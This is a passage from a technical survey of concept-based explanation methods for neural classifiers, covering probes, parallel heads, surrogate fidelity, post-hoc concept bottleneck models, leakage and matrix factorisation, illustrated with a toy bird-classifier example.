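Ravichander and colleagues found that their sentence models retained tense even when it was useless, and they built an artificial task to see how easily this happens. A network receives two strings made of the letters a and b and has to decide whether they begin with the same letter. In half of the strings, the researchers inserted a third letter, c, at a random place after the first letter. The c has no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it from the network's features well above chance. Changing the probe's size had little consistent effect. Shrinking the network reduced the probe's accuracy, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the reason such information survives.

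Earlier training also accounts for some of the concepts that can be read from hidden features. The roughly 80% accuracy for tense came from models that started with word vectors learned from other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 63%. Likewise, a head on a classifier first trained on ImageNet may find features for crowns or beaks that are left over from that training and play no part in the current task.

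More recent work changes the features directly and checks whether the output changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes. Such a network keeps separate features for each patch of the image, plus a summary vector from which it computes the answer. They ran the network on pairs of images with different numbers of shapes, copied features from one run into the other, and checked whether the count changed. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the count from the patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches' features did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate on the same patches, but copying their features could change the answer.

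With the summary vector, by contrast, a probe could read the count by the middle layers, but copying the vector affected the answer only near the end. A head attached to the middle of this network would thus report the count correctly from features that did not yet determine the answer. The patches also show that a low probe score is poor evidence that features are unimportant. These results come from one small network and 20 pairs of images, so the layers where the count is readable but not yet used could be quite different in other networks or with other images.

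Language models show the same gap to varying degrees. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied networks that process balanced brackets. Probes could read how deeply a bracket was nested, even in sequences unlike the training data, but removing the directions the probes had found had almost no effect on behaviour. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found a smaller gap. Two Llama models scored fairly well both on reading a relation between concepts and on changing the predicted word through it, while Qwen3 14B often did reasonably well on reading the relation but poorly on changing the word. A decodable concept may well be in use, but how often seems to depend on the model.

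A probe's vector can still help find what a model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that tells true statements from false ones and split its vector into smaller features. Removing the features most aligned with the probe rarely changed the language model's behaviour. Removing features chosen by both their alignment and how active they were changed it in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often.

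### A parallel head in a self-driving car

Kenny and colleagues, who rebuilt the last layer of a driving planner around concepts, also tried the parallel design. They left the original planner in control of the car, trained a concept classifier on the same features, and displayed its output on a screen for the driver. They warn that this version "may be less faithful to the model's reasoning process", because the planner doesn't use the concepts to choose between trajectories. They also say there is ample evidence that such explanations are often faithful, but the two papers they cite introduced LIME and SHAP, which, unlike a parallel concept classifier, fit an explanation to a model's outputs.

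One of the three road events involved the parallel version. The car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up area, and the driver assumed the area was the cause. The screen showed a high probability for "Close to another vehicle", which suggested that the cause was some parked cars instead. When the driver moved the car further from the parked cars and switched self-driving back on, the probability fell and the car set off.

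Here the head's output was a good guess, but most of the evidence came from moving the car. The output alone would have been weak support, because nine in ten of the same concept's detections in the rebuilt planner were wrong on held-out data (10% precision), and the parallel version may have been no better. Moving the car may also have changed other things, such as its position relative to the pick-up area.

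In a second event, with the rebuilt planner, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone while the screen showed "Approaching stopped vehicle". When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place with a similar concept reading, so the cone was not the cause.

Kenny and colleagues then showed videos of the events to 120 people online. Half saw the concept explanations, and the others read only that the car had learned from human drivers. On a seven-point scale, agreement with the driver's mistaken first guess averaged 3.37 with the concepts and 5.46 without. The parked-car explanation, which came from the parallel head, also changed people's minds, with an effect of 0.83 standard deviations. But the viewers had no way to tell whether the planner had used the concept on the screen.

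## Heads trained to reproduce the classifier's output

A parallel head can be accurate whatever the last layer does, because its training loss doesn't include the classifier's output. An obvious remedy is to include it. The engineer adds a surrogate $s$, which predicts the classifier's output from the concept scores, and trains it along with the head $q$:

$$L(q,s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell_c\big(q(h(x_i)),c_i\big)+\lambda\,\ell_f\big(s(q(h(x_i))),f(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

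The first term is the concept error, as before. The second is the mismatch between the surrogate's prediction and the fixed classifier's output $f(x_i)$, which can be a label, a probability or a logit. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. The target is the classifier's output even where the classifier is wrong, so the concept scores have to carry enough information to reproduce its mistakes too.

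### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is the usual measure of how well the surrogate matches the classifier, but papers calculate it differently. Sarkar and colleagues use the share of inputs on which the two give the same label. *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) uses 1 minus the mean absolute difference between the two scores. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) defines fidelity as 1 minus the average loss, for any choice of loss, which covers both cases.

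In the toy example, comparing only labels can hide the classifier's use of foliage, a shortcut that comparing scores would reveal. If the crown and the cheek patch are either both present or both absent in every photograph, classifier A's score is $3.5r + 2b - 2.5$. The label is then "cardinal" exactly when the crown is present, with or without foliage, so a surrogate that uses only the crown has 100% label fidelity. But foliage raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.95 when the crown is present, and from 0.08 to 0.38 when it is absent. If all four kinds of photograph are equally common, a crown-only surrogate can reach at most 87% on the measure that compares probabilities.

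### Compressing a layer into a few features

The module that Qi and colleagues attach to a bird classifier has no concept labels, so the first term of the loss drops out. Without that term, the module could reproduce the logit perfectly with a single feature equal to it, which would explain nothing. To prevent this, they add one term that requires the module's five features to rebuild part of the original layer and another that penalises overlap between the five.

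They trained a separate module for each of the 200 CUB species, using 50 photographs of the species and 8,000 of other birds. To test a module, they replaced the classifier's logit for that species with the module's approximation and checked whether the label changed. On new photographs it stayed the same 99.99% of the time. For ten kinds of room in Places365, a collection of scene photographs, the figure was 94.79%. (The test is lenient in one respect, since all the other logits keep their original values.)

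Qi and colleagues' main finding is that a few features are enough to rebuild the logit for a bird. Any features beyond five ended up with zero weight. They also kept only the image regions that the five features highlighted, filled in the rest, and ran the classifier again. Across 30 species, its accuracy fell only from 88% to 84%. When they chose the regions using a single heatmap for the logit instead, accuracy fell to 67%.

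However, a plain network without the two extra terms had a label fidelity of 100.0%. Its five features overlapped more, and each one spread over more parts of the bird. The two modules explain the same logit differently at practically the same fidelity because of the extra terms the researchers chose.

*MACE* also finds its own concepts, ten for each class, but works on the grid of features from the last convolutional layer. For each concept, it computes a weighted sum of the features at every position, which gives a map of where the concept appears. A small network converts the map into a code of 32 numbers that should stay the same wherever the concept, such as an ear or leg, is in the picture. A weighted sum of the code gives the concept's relevance, which can be negative. The relevances for a class add up to a score, and training fits the corresponding probability to the classifier's.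 Another layer uses the codes to rebuild the output of the classifier's first dense layer, and the classifier's remaining layers must produce nearly the same probabilities from the rebuilt output as from the original.

The experiments used ten animal classes, with about 400 images each, and ten classes from Places365. *MACE* measures faithfulness by masking instead of by agreement. Hiding the regions of all the concepts lowered the class probability more than hiding the regions chosen by several heatmap methods. Hiding only the ears barely changed the prediction, probably because the other concepts made up for them. In most of the images shown, the background had very high relevance. A result like this would expose classifier A's use of foliage, and a head limited to a list of animal parts could not have produced it. But the relevance figures come from a different layer than the one that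 feeds back into the classifier, so a good match in the rebuilt output doesn't confirm them.

### Surrogates built on labelled concepts

*Now You See Me (CME)* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2020) starts from labelled concepts, whereas features that a network finds for itself still need names. For each concept, CME trains a predictor on every layer of the classifier and keeps the most accurate one, so different concepts can come from different layers. It then fits a decision tree or a logistic model to predict the classifier's labels from the concepts.

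The first test of CME used dSprites, a set of computer-drawn shapes that covers every combination of shape, size, rotation and position. One classifier recognised shape, and another recognised both shape and size. With 100 labelled images, CME's surrogates had a fidelity of 100% and 99.3% respectively. CME predicted the relevant concepts well and the irrelevant ones poorly, and the tree for the first classifier separated the classes by shape, as it should. However, both classifiers were always right, so copying their output was the same task as predicting the true label.

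On the CUB birds, fidelity was only 74.4%. Kazhdan and colleagues conclude that the classifier, which was 82.7% accurate, relies on information outside the 112 attributes. This is reasonable, since even a concept bottleneck model trained on the same attributes reached only 75.7% accuracy. But some of the shortfall could come from CME misreading the attributes, because it got at least four wrong in a quarter of the test photographs. A low fidelity score doesn't distinguish between problems with the vocabulary, the concept readers and the form of the surrogate.

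ConceptDistil separates what is in the input from what matters to the classifier. Its "data explanation" lists the concepts present, and its "classifier explanation" gives each concept's contribution to the score. Bento and colleagues built it for analysts who review online purchases for fraud, with six concepts such as "Suspicious Email" and "Good Customer History". It reads the transaction itself, not hidden features, so it also works for classifiers made of decision trees. (By the definition used here, that makes it a surrogate beside the classifier and not a head on it.)

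Analysts labelled 2,643 transactions by hand. Models trained on some of these then assigned approximate labels to about 460,000 more. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proves that, for a design that rebuilds the last layer, labelling errors don't matter if they are uncorrelated with the classifier's features.

ConceptDistil's best fidelity was 91.4% for a tree-based classifier and 97.1% for a neural network. A surrogate without concepts reached 93.3% and 98.4%, so including concepts lowered fidelity by one or two points. In another version, Bento and colleagues trained the concept model first and froze it while fitting the surrogate. Fidelity fell to 88.1% and 94.7%, but the concept scores became slightly more accurate. Training for fidelity can therefore make a score a less accurate measure of the concept it is named after. In the toy example, a head without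 a foliage concept could reduce its mismatch with classifier A by raising the "crown" score whenever there was foliage.

The classifier explanation has a more serious weakness. The surrogate's output is

$$s(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,q_i(x),$$

where $q_i(x)$ is a concept score and the weights $\alpha_i(x)$ are positive and add up to 1. A separate network computes the weights from the raw input, so information can reach the output without passing through the concepts. Suppose the only concepts are a red crown, with a score of 1, and a yellow belly, with a score of 0. To match classifier A's probability of 0.73 against open sky, the surrogate puts a weight of 0.73 on the crown. If the same bird sits in foliage, the probability is 0.95, and the surrogate can match it by raising the crown's weight to 0.95. The explanation would then attribute the whole increase to the crown, although only the background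 had changed. Because no weight can be negative, "Good Customer History" can also never receive a negative contribution to the fraud score.

*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) allows negative contributions and arranges the concepts in a causal graph. On one task, telling warblers from other birds in the CUB photographs, the surrogate with fixed weights had a fidelity of 94.3%. A second version computes the weights separately for each photograph and takes the classifier's score as an input. It reached 98.8%, above the 96.3% of a surrogate with no concepts, and Moreira and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra input. But a surrogate that is given the classifier's score can reproduce it without the concepts, so the 98.8% is weaker evidence than the 94.3%. The 94.3% is also less impressive than it looks, because only about 13% of the birds are warblers. If the classifier's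 average score is close to that share, a surrogate that always returned 0 would have a fidelity of about 87%.

### Training the classifier and the surrogate together

Sarkar and colleagues added the same mismatch term to the classifier's loss, so during training the classifier can also move towards the surrogate, rather than only the surrogate moving towards it. Without concept labels, fidelity ranged from 90.2% on ImageNet to 99.1% on CIFAR-10. With labelled attributes, it was 95.9% on CUB.

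This is far above CME's 74.4%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Sarkar and colleagues used a different network, fewer photographs and all 312 attributes. One likely reason for the gap is that their classifier could change to suit the explanation.

### Agreement without imitation

Two models can agree simply because both are good at the task. A fidelity score therefore needs to be compared with the score of a model that was not trained to imitate the classifier.

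| Surrogate | Task | Fidelity | Model not trained to imitate the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Birds | 99.99% | 69.28% (trained only to rebuild the layer) |
| Qi and colleagues | Rooms | 94.79% | 88.42% (trained only to rebuild the layer) |
| Kazhdan and colleagues | Birds | 74.4% | 77.5% (concept bottleneck trained on true labels) |

The model in the last row, which learned only from true labels, agrees with the classifier more often than the surrogate does. It identified about 75.7% of the test photographs correctly, and the classifier about 82.7%, so both would be right on about 63% even if their errors were unrelated. Much of the 77.5% agreement may therefore reflect facts about birds.

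Photographs that the classifier gets wrong would be a better test. A surrogate that has only learned to recognise birds should often disagree with the classifier on them, while one that has captured how the classifier works should make many of the same mistakes. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a related problem in networks that predict quantities instead of classes. Linear surrogates could match a network closely overall and still miss what made it more accurate than simpler models. Some predicted the true values less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

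### When two concepts always occur together

*SurroCBM* (2023), a method that explains several classifiers with one shared set of concepts, requires close mimicry so that its explanations will be reliable. But even perfect mimicry doesn't guarantee this. If the crown and the cheek patch always occur together, any surrogate of the form

$$w\,r + (3.5-w)\,k + 2b - 2.5,$$

matches both classifier A and classifier B exactly, whatever the value of $w$. It can give all the weight to the crown, or all of it to the cheek patch, and still have perfect fidelity. The concept term of the loss can't settle the matter either, because the labels for the two marks are identical.

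In practice, the engineer's settings determine the head's weights. A penalty on the squares of the weights gives each mark a weight of 1.75, for both A and B. A penalty on the number of concepts keeps one mark and drops the other, but the data don't determine which one it keeps. Neither result matches the actual weights of A or B.

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove the general point with an equally small example, in which two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. The classifier returns 1 when $x_2 \ge 0$, and the explanation returns 1 when $x_1 \ge 0$. The explanation has perfect fidelity even though it uses the wrong feature.

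They then tested how this could affect people's trust. Using records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail, they deliberately built a classifier that used race and gender but ignored previous jail terms and missed court dates. They fitted three sets of rules to it, each with a fidelity between 97% and 99%. Of the law students who saw the classifier's own rules, 9% said they would trust it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw rules that used jail terms and missed court dates but not race or gender. The study split 41 participants into four groups, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is very large.

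A model fitted to a classifier's output can also use a feature that the classifier does not. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through race's correlations with age and criminal history. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

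### Data that would make fidelity more informative

High fidelity on new images shows that the surrogate's inputs are enough to predict the classifier's output on images of that kind. When those inputs are concept scores, however, Moreira and colleagues warn that values between 0 and 1 can carry information beyond the concept itself, as when a "crown" score rises slightly because foliage is present. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would remove most of this extra information. Even then, high fidelity would show only that the concepts are enough to predict the output, not that the classifier uses them.

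Images in which the concepts occur separately provide better evidence. For a bird with only a cheek patch against open sky, classifier A gives a probability of 0.12 and B gives 0.62. The surrogate with equal weights gives 0.32, which matches neither. The dSprites results are stronger than the bird results in this respect because the dSprites images contain every combination of shape and size, so a surrogate can't use one in place of the other.

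A few such images in a large test set would hardly affect the average. Suppose one photograph in 100 shows a bird with only one of the marks, against open sky. A surrogate with B's weights that stood in for A would mislabel all of these, but its overall fidelity would still be 99%. Its fidelity on those photographs alone would be 0%, so engineers should report that figure separately.

If no such photographs exist, researchers can try changing the hidden features. *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg, 2018) builds on the module of Qi and colleagues. The method compresses a layer into a few coded concepts, rebuilds the layer from the codes, and passes the result through the rest of the original network. Training puts most of the weight on keeping the network's final output the same. Researchers can then change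 one code and see how the output of the network itself, rather than a surrogate, responds. In the toy example, removing the crown from the code would lower A's score by 3 and B's by only 0.5.

Changing a code may still produce features that no real image would, although Harradon and colleagues expect this to be less of a problem than when researchers alter the features directly. The method also needs separate codes for the two marks. If the crown and the cheek patch always occur together in the training photographs, one code is enough to rebuild both, and changing it would again fail to separate their effects.

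## Replacing the last layer with one built on named concepts

A surrogate can match a classifier on every test photograph and still put its weight on the wrong mark, because the classifier computes the label without using the surrogate. Another remedy is to replace the classifier's last layer with one that computes the label from the concept scores alone. The frozen layers still produce $h(x)$, but each concept's contribution is now a term in the sum that determines the label.

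### From concept scores to a label

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the result a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. Each concept score $q_i(x)$ is the projection of $h(x)$ onto the concept's vector $v_i$, and the new last layer gives class $c$ the logit

$$F_c(x)=\beta_c+\sum_i w_{ci}\,q_i(x),$$

so the contribution of concept $i$ is its weight times its score, $w_{ci}\,q_i(x)$. The contributions and the constant add up to the logit with nothing left over. Training fits the weights to the true labels and leaves most of them at zero.

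A classifier that separates malignant from benign skin lesions scored 0.947 when rebuilt on eight concepts, compared with 0.963 for the original, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Blue-whitish veils and irregular streaks counted towards "malignant" and regular streaks towards "benign", which agrees with medical knowledge. On a second collection of lesions, the rebuilt model scored 0.736 and the original 0.821. The paper describes this as matching the original, which seems generous. The loss was also large on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with a list of 170 general concepts.

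Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that the weights may not reflect a concept's causal effect. A change in one score changes the logit by a known amount, but changing the property in the image could change several scores because the concept vectors can overlap.

### The residual path

If the concept list leaves out something the task needs, accuracy suffers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' answer is a second path from the hidden features to the logit:

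$$F_c(x)=\beta_c+\sum_i w_{ci}\,q_i(x)+r_c(h(x)).$$

The residual $r_c$ is a weighted sum of all the hidden features, none of which has a name. It is fit after the concept weights are fixed, so adding it doesn't change them. On CIFAR-100 the residual raised accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%, so at least 16 in every 100 test photographs got the right label only because of it.

Suppose an engineer rebuilds the last layer of classifier A with concepts for the crown and the cheek patch but none for foliage. The concepts could supply $3r+0.5k-2.5$ and the residual $2b$. For a bird in foliage with both marks, 2 of the 5.5 positive points then come from the unnamed residual, so a sentence that mentions only the crown and the cheek patch omits over a third of the positive evidence. The engineer could report the residual's contribution separately, but a reader still wouldn't know that it stood for foliage.

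According to Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the residual changes the label only when the concepts alone would give the wrong one. This helps accuracy, but on those photographs the named concepts favour a different class from the one the model returns. They also acknowledge that the residual may dominate when the concept list is too poor for the task.

### Concepts without labelled images

Fitting the vectors $v_i$ still requires example images of every concept. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) get the concept names and labels from other models instead. For each class, they prompt GPT-3 to list the features most important for recognising it, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They remove long phrases, near-synonyms of a class name or of another concept, and concepts that CLIP does not find in the training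 images. They then use CLIP to score every training image against every remaining phrase, and train a projection of $h(x)$ so that each output rises and falls with CLIP's scores for its phrase. They drop any output that matches its phrase too weakly on held-out images. The new last layer has 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

On the CUB birds, this lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, from 76.7% to 74.3%. The method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues lost the same amount, from 61.2% to 58.8%. Both papers say they used a ResNet-18 from the same public collection, but they report different accuracies for it before any change, so most of the gap between the two methods' results probably comes from how the researchers set up the test.

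Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, also record where each concept appears. They draw a red circle at each of 49 positions in every training image, which makes CLIP's score depend mainly on the circled region, and train a projection to reproduce the resulting maps. Pooling each map gives one score per concept, and the contribution is again weight times score, after standardising the score. In one example, the model labelled a traffic light as a parking meter, and the maps showed that it had read the lights as street signs. Raising the scores for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that region corrected the label. (A still photograph can't show an ability to change colour, so that score must stand for something else.)

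Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, extract the concepts from the image encoder, which in their case is CLIP's own. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds the features from a small number of active units. For each unit, a multimodal model, which accepts both images and text, describes the images that activate it most, and a language model condenses the descriptions into short phrases and rates them. A search then keeps the phrases whose CLIP text vectors $t_j$ best rebuild the image features. For each image,

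$$h(x)\approx\sum_j a_j(x)\,t_j,$$

where only a few of the strengths $a_j(x)$ are nonzero. Gong and colleagues discard whatever the phrases can't rebuild and fit a linear layer to the rest. If $u_c$ holds that layer's weights for class $c$, phrase $j$ contributes $a_j(x)\,(u_c\cdot t_j)$ to the logit. Over 11 datasets the average accuracy was 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for a linear layer on the full features. However, the rating step gives low scores to shortcuts such as background features. A vocabulary chosen this way would probably leave out foliage, even if the rebuilt features still carried some information about it under other names.

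Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, do without CLIP and train on the classifier's own output. A small network maps $h(x)$ to a vector $m(x)$ in the space of a text encoder, where the similarity between $m(x)$ and a phrase such as "an image of a goldfish" serves as the score for that class. Training adjusts the small network until these scores reproduce the original classifier's probabilities for all the classes. The text encoder can then place any other word in the same space. If $t_i$ is now its vector for concept $i$ and $u_c$ its vector for class $c$, the contribution is

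$$\big(m(x)\cdot t_i\big)\big(t_i\cdot u_c\big).$$

The first factor is the concept score, and the second replaces the learned weight, so the new last layer needs no training at all.

Three of these papers report results for a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has an accuracy of 76.1% with its own last layer.

| New last layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Oikarinen and colleagues, sparse weights | 72.0% |
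| Benou and Riklin Raviv, sparse weights | 75.3% |
| Benou and Riklin Raviv, all weights allowed | 76.3% |
| Sammani and colleagues, 20,000 common words | 73.9% |

The last method has a weakness that accuracy doesn't reveal. The weight between "red crown" and "cardinal" depends only on the text encoder, so it would be the same for classifiers A and B. The concept scores may also depend heavily on the text encoder, because class names are the only phrases used in training. One of Sammani and colleagues' explanations for a "scorpion" label includes the concept "venomous", which nobody can see in a photograph but the encoder could associate with the word "scorpion". Another explains "dumbbell" by a lifted arm. They take this as a sign that the classifier learned to associate dumbbells with arms, a bias that earlier research had documented. They may be right, but a text encoder would probably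 make the same association. Testing the method on a photograph of a dumbbell on an empty floor would help to show whether the association comes from the classifier or the text encoder.

### Which classifier does the explanation describe?

Akash and colleagues object that the explained model is no longer the deployed one. This objection is serious when the new layer learns from true labels, as in most of these methods, because training then uses $h(x)$ and the labels but never the old last layer. Classifiers A and B would therefore get the same new layer and the same explanations, just as with a parallel head.

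Sammani and colleagues make a related objection to concept labels from CLIP. They argue that a model trained on these labels interprets images through CLIP's measure of similarity, which is not very different from replacing the old classifier with CLIP. The new model can also inherit CLIP's faults, such as its tendency to be misled by text in the image.

One response is to deploy the new model, as Kenny and colleagues did with their driving planner. The owner then has to accept some loss of accuracy and retest the model, because it can disagree with the original on individual images even when their accuracies are close.

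The other reply is to train the new layer to match the old one. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the loss that pulls the new model's logits towards those of an ordinary linear layer on the same features. The term is meant to recover accuracy, but an engineer could use the deployed last layer as the target instead. The test of success would then be fidelity to that layer, which these papers rarely report. Accuracy is a poor substitute because models with similar accuracy can still disagree on many images. If the original ResNet-50 is right on 76.1% of images and Sammani and colleagues' version on 73.9%, the two could give the same label on anything from 50% to 98% of them. In Sammani and colleagues' method, only the mapping into the text space is trained to match the classifier. The concept step comes afterwards, so training does not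 correct any mismatch it introduces.

### Concepts from the classifier's own features

A third approach also replaces the last layer, but takes the concepts for the new one from the old classifier. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind. Engineers Ireland, a professional body, reported that the method "extracts concepts the model has already learnt" and limits each prediction to five of them.

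De Santis and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the hidden features of a frozen classifier. GPT-4.1, a multimodal model, names each unit after comparing ten images that activate it with ten that don't, and then marks the concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images. The researchers train a new concept layer on these marks, followed by a sparse last layer trained on the true labels. They don't use the autoencoder's units as concept scores because they regard each name as only a hypothesis about what its unit detects.

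The resulting concepts therefore come less directly from the classifier than the news report suggests. A score in the finished model estimates whether GPT-4.1 would mark the concept as present in the image, which may differ from what the original unit responded to. On the CUB attributes, GPT-4.1's marks agreed with the human labels 69% of the time, though those labels contain many errors. The old last layer is used only to check that removing rarely active units does little harm to its predictions. A and B would probably end up with nearly the same vocabulary.

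The limit of five concepts is also loose, because the paper defines it as the average number of concepts needed to cover 95% of the total contribution to a class, ignoring signs. The bird model with this setting still has nonzero weights for 271 of its 278 concepts. Even so, its explanations can be very short. For a photograph of a great grey shrike, "black mask across eyes" contributes 4.64 to the logit, "gray body with white underparts" 1.75 and "white wingbars on gray wings" 1.6. Two more concepts add about 0.5 together, and the other 273 add almost nothing. In a competing model, the largest contribution for the same photograph is 1.8 from "NOT red shoulders", the product of a negative score and a negative weight. "NOT large black spider" also raises the shrike logit in that model.

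With this limit, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 73.7% on the CUB birds, from 79.4% to 72.8% on skin lesions and from 76.2% to 72.2% on ImageNet. De Santis told Engineers Ireland that models without such explanations still do better. Andreas Hotho, a data scientist who was not involved, suggested that drawing concepts from a model's own internals could make explanations more faithful to that model. This is plausible for the vocabulary. Testing it for the explanations would require comparing the new model's decisions with the old one's, but the paper compares only their accuracies.

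### Leakage

When the last layer computes the label from the concept scores, the model certainly uses them, but a score may not measure what its name describes. Leakage occurs when a score also carries information about the class beyond the concept it is named for, and the last layer can learn to use that information.

De Santis and colleagues tested an earlier method, VLG-CBM, which assigns each concept to certain classes and has an object detector look for the concept only in images of those classes. They replaced all the concept names with meaningless phrases such as "bird pizza" and retrained the model. On the CUB birds, the retrained model came close to the original classifier's accuracy with an average of only about 1.5 concepts per prediction. If the detector can mark "bird pizza" as present only in photographs of one species, a layer that learns to predict the mark has practically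 learned to recognise that species. When De Santis and colleagues had the detector check every image for every concept, accuracy dropped substantially for both the real and the random names.

Leakage also affects their own method. With three to five concepts per prediction, models with real concept names were clearly more accurate than models with random ones, but with ten or more concepts the two were about equally accurate. Short explanations therefore reduce leakage and are easier to read, although models with random names still do much better than chance.

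Leakage can also occur without any fault in the labels. If both new layers are linear, the second can undo the first. Suppose an engineer rebuilds classifier A's last layer with three arbitrary vectors, and names the scores "pizza" for $r+k$, "violin" for $k+b$ and "Tuesday" for $r+b$. The formula

$$0.75\,(r+k)-0.25\,(k+b)+2.25\,(r+b)-2.5$$

simplifies to $3r+0.5k+2b-2.5$, which is classifier A. The new model has perfect fidelity, and its largest contribution for the bird with both marks against open sky is 2.25 from "Tuesday". So training the new layer to match the old one, even with complete success, does nothing to ensure that the names are right.

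The same thing can happen in any network with at least as many independent concept vectors as hidden features. Benou and Riklin Raviv's version without sparse weights has 4,741 concepts for 2,048 features, so its 76.3% accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts mean anything. Tapli and colleagues got over 85% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet when the concepts were random strings of letters, and also when they were terms from Roman law. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that, on CIFAR-100, several published ways of choosing concepts gave only marginally higher accuracy than using the same number of random vectors. Tapli and colleagues propose adding a nonlinear step between the hidden features and the concept scores, so that the two layers can't merge into one. This prevents the exact cancellation in the toy example, but a score could still carry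 extra information about the class.

A more direct test is to stop the last layer from adapting to the concept scores. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* uses computer-drawn objects in 36 classes, each defined by a shape, a colour and a texture. When the researchers fitted the concept vectors on abstract patterns instead of the objects, a learned last layer still classified every object correctly. Replacing that layer with the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes reduced accuracy to 21%. The same replacement reduced accuracy from 99% to 54% with concept labels from CLIP, and from 100% to 4% with labels from an object detector, where guessing would give 3%. The researchers treat such misread concepts as a separate problem from leakage, since either can occur without the other. In both cases, a learned last layer can get the label right from scores that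 don't measure the concepts they are named after. For birds, a field guide could supply an approximate version of the correct rule.

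## Splitting hidden features into concepts and testing them by removal

Factorisation keeps the classifier's last layer and rewrites the hidden features as a sum of a few parts. An engineer can then remove the parts one by one to see which ones the label depends on.

### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Suppose an engineer stores the hidden features of many images in a matrix $A$, with one row per image and one column per feature. Non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF, looks for two smaller matrices, neither with negative entries, whose product comes as close as possible to $A$:

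$$A\approx UW^{\top},\qquad \min_{U\ge 0,\;W\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert A-UW^{\top}\rVert^2 .$$

Each column of $W$ is a part, and the matching column of $U$ gives that part's strength in each image. The engineer chooses the number of parts, often 25 per class.

Take two photographs from the toy bird example. Both birds have a red crown and a black cheek patch, one against open sky and the other in foliage, so their features are $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$. Two parts are enough to rebuild them exactly:

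$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

One part is the two marks together, and the other is foliage. To find out what they do to the label, write $\omega_c$ for the last layer's weights for class $c$, $w_j$ for part $j$, $u_j(x)$ for its strength in image $x$, and $e(x)$ for whatever the parts fail to rebuild. Then

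$$F_c(x)=\beta_c+\sum_j u_j(x)\,(w_j\cdot\omega_c)+e(x)\cdot\omega_c .$$

In classifier A, the marks contribute $3+0.5=3.5$ and the foliage 2, so the second bird's score is $3.5+2-2.5=3.0$. The shortcut appears in the explanation even though nobody put it on a list of concepts. Classifier B gets the same two contributions, because the parts don't separate the crown from the cheek patch.

Another exact factorisation uses the parts $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$, each with a strength of 1 in one photograph and 0 in the other. The second bird's score then comes from a single part that contributes 5.5, and foliage is no longer a separate part. Reconstruction error is zero for both factorisations, so it can't be used to choose between them. A third row containing only foliage, $(0,0,1)$, would rule out the second factorisation, since no non-negative mixture of its parts produces that row.

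ICE, the method in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020), gets such rows by factorising the grid of features before the network averages it. Each position has its own row, so a patch of leaves can appear without the bird. ICE passes the rebuilt features back through the classifier, so the loss of information can be measured. If the network only averages the grid and then takes a weighted sum, the formula for $F_c(x)$ is exact, and a part's weight $w_j\cdot\omega_c$ is the same for every image. Like the residual path in a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, the term $e(x)\cdot\omega_c$ has no name.

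Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with two other ways of finding parts. Principal component analysis, which allows negative values, reproduced the outputs of a ResNet-50 best, with NMF close behind. Clustering, which assigns each position to exactly one part, was the worst. But the components were hard for people to recognise. In an online study with 157 participants, people saw a highlighted region and chose which of five sets of example images showed the same part. For an ImageNet classifier they were right 74% of the time with NMF, 66% with clustering and 38% with principal components, where guessing gives 20%. For a CUB classifier the figures were 81%, 79% and 57%. (The lead of NMF over clustering was statistically significant in only one of the three set-ups.)

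### CRAFT: crops and random masks

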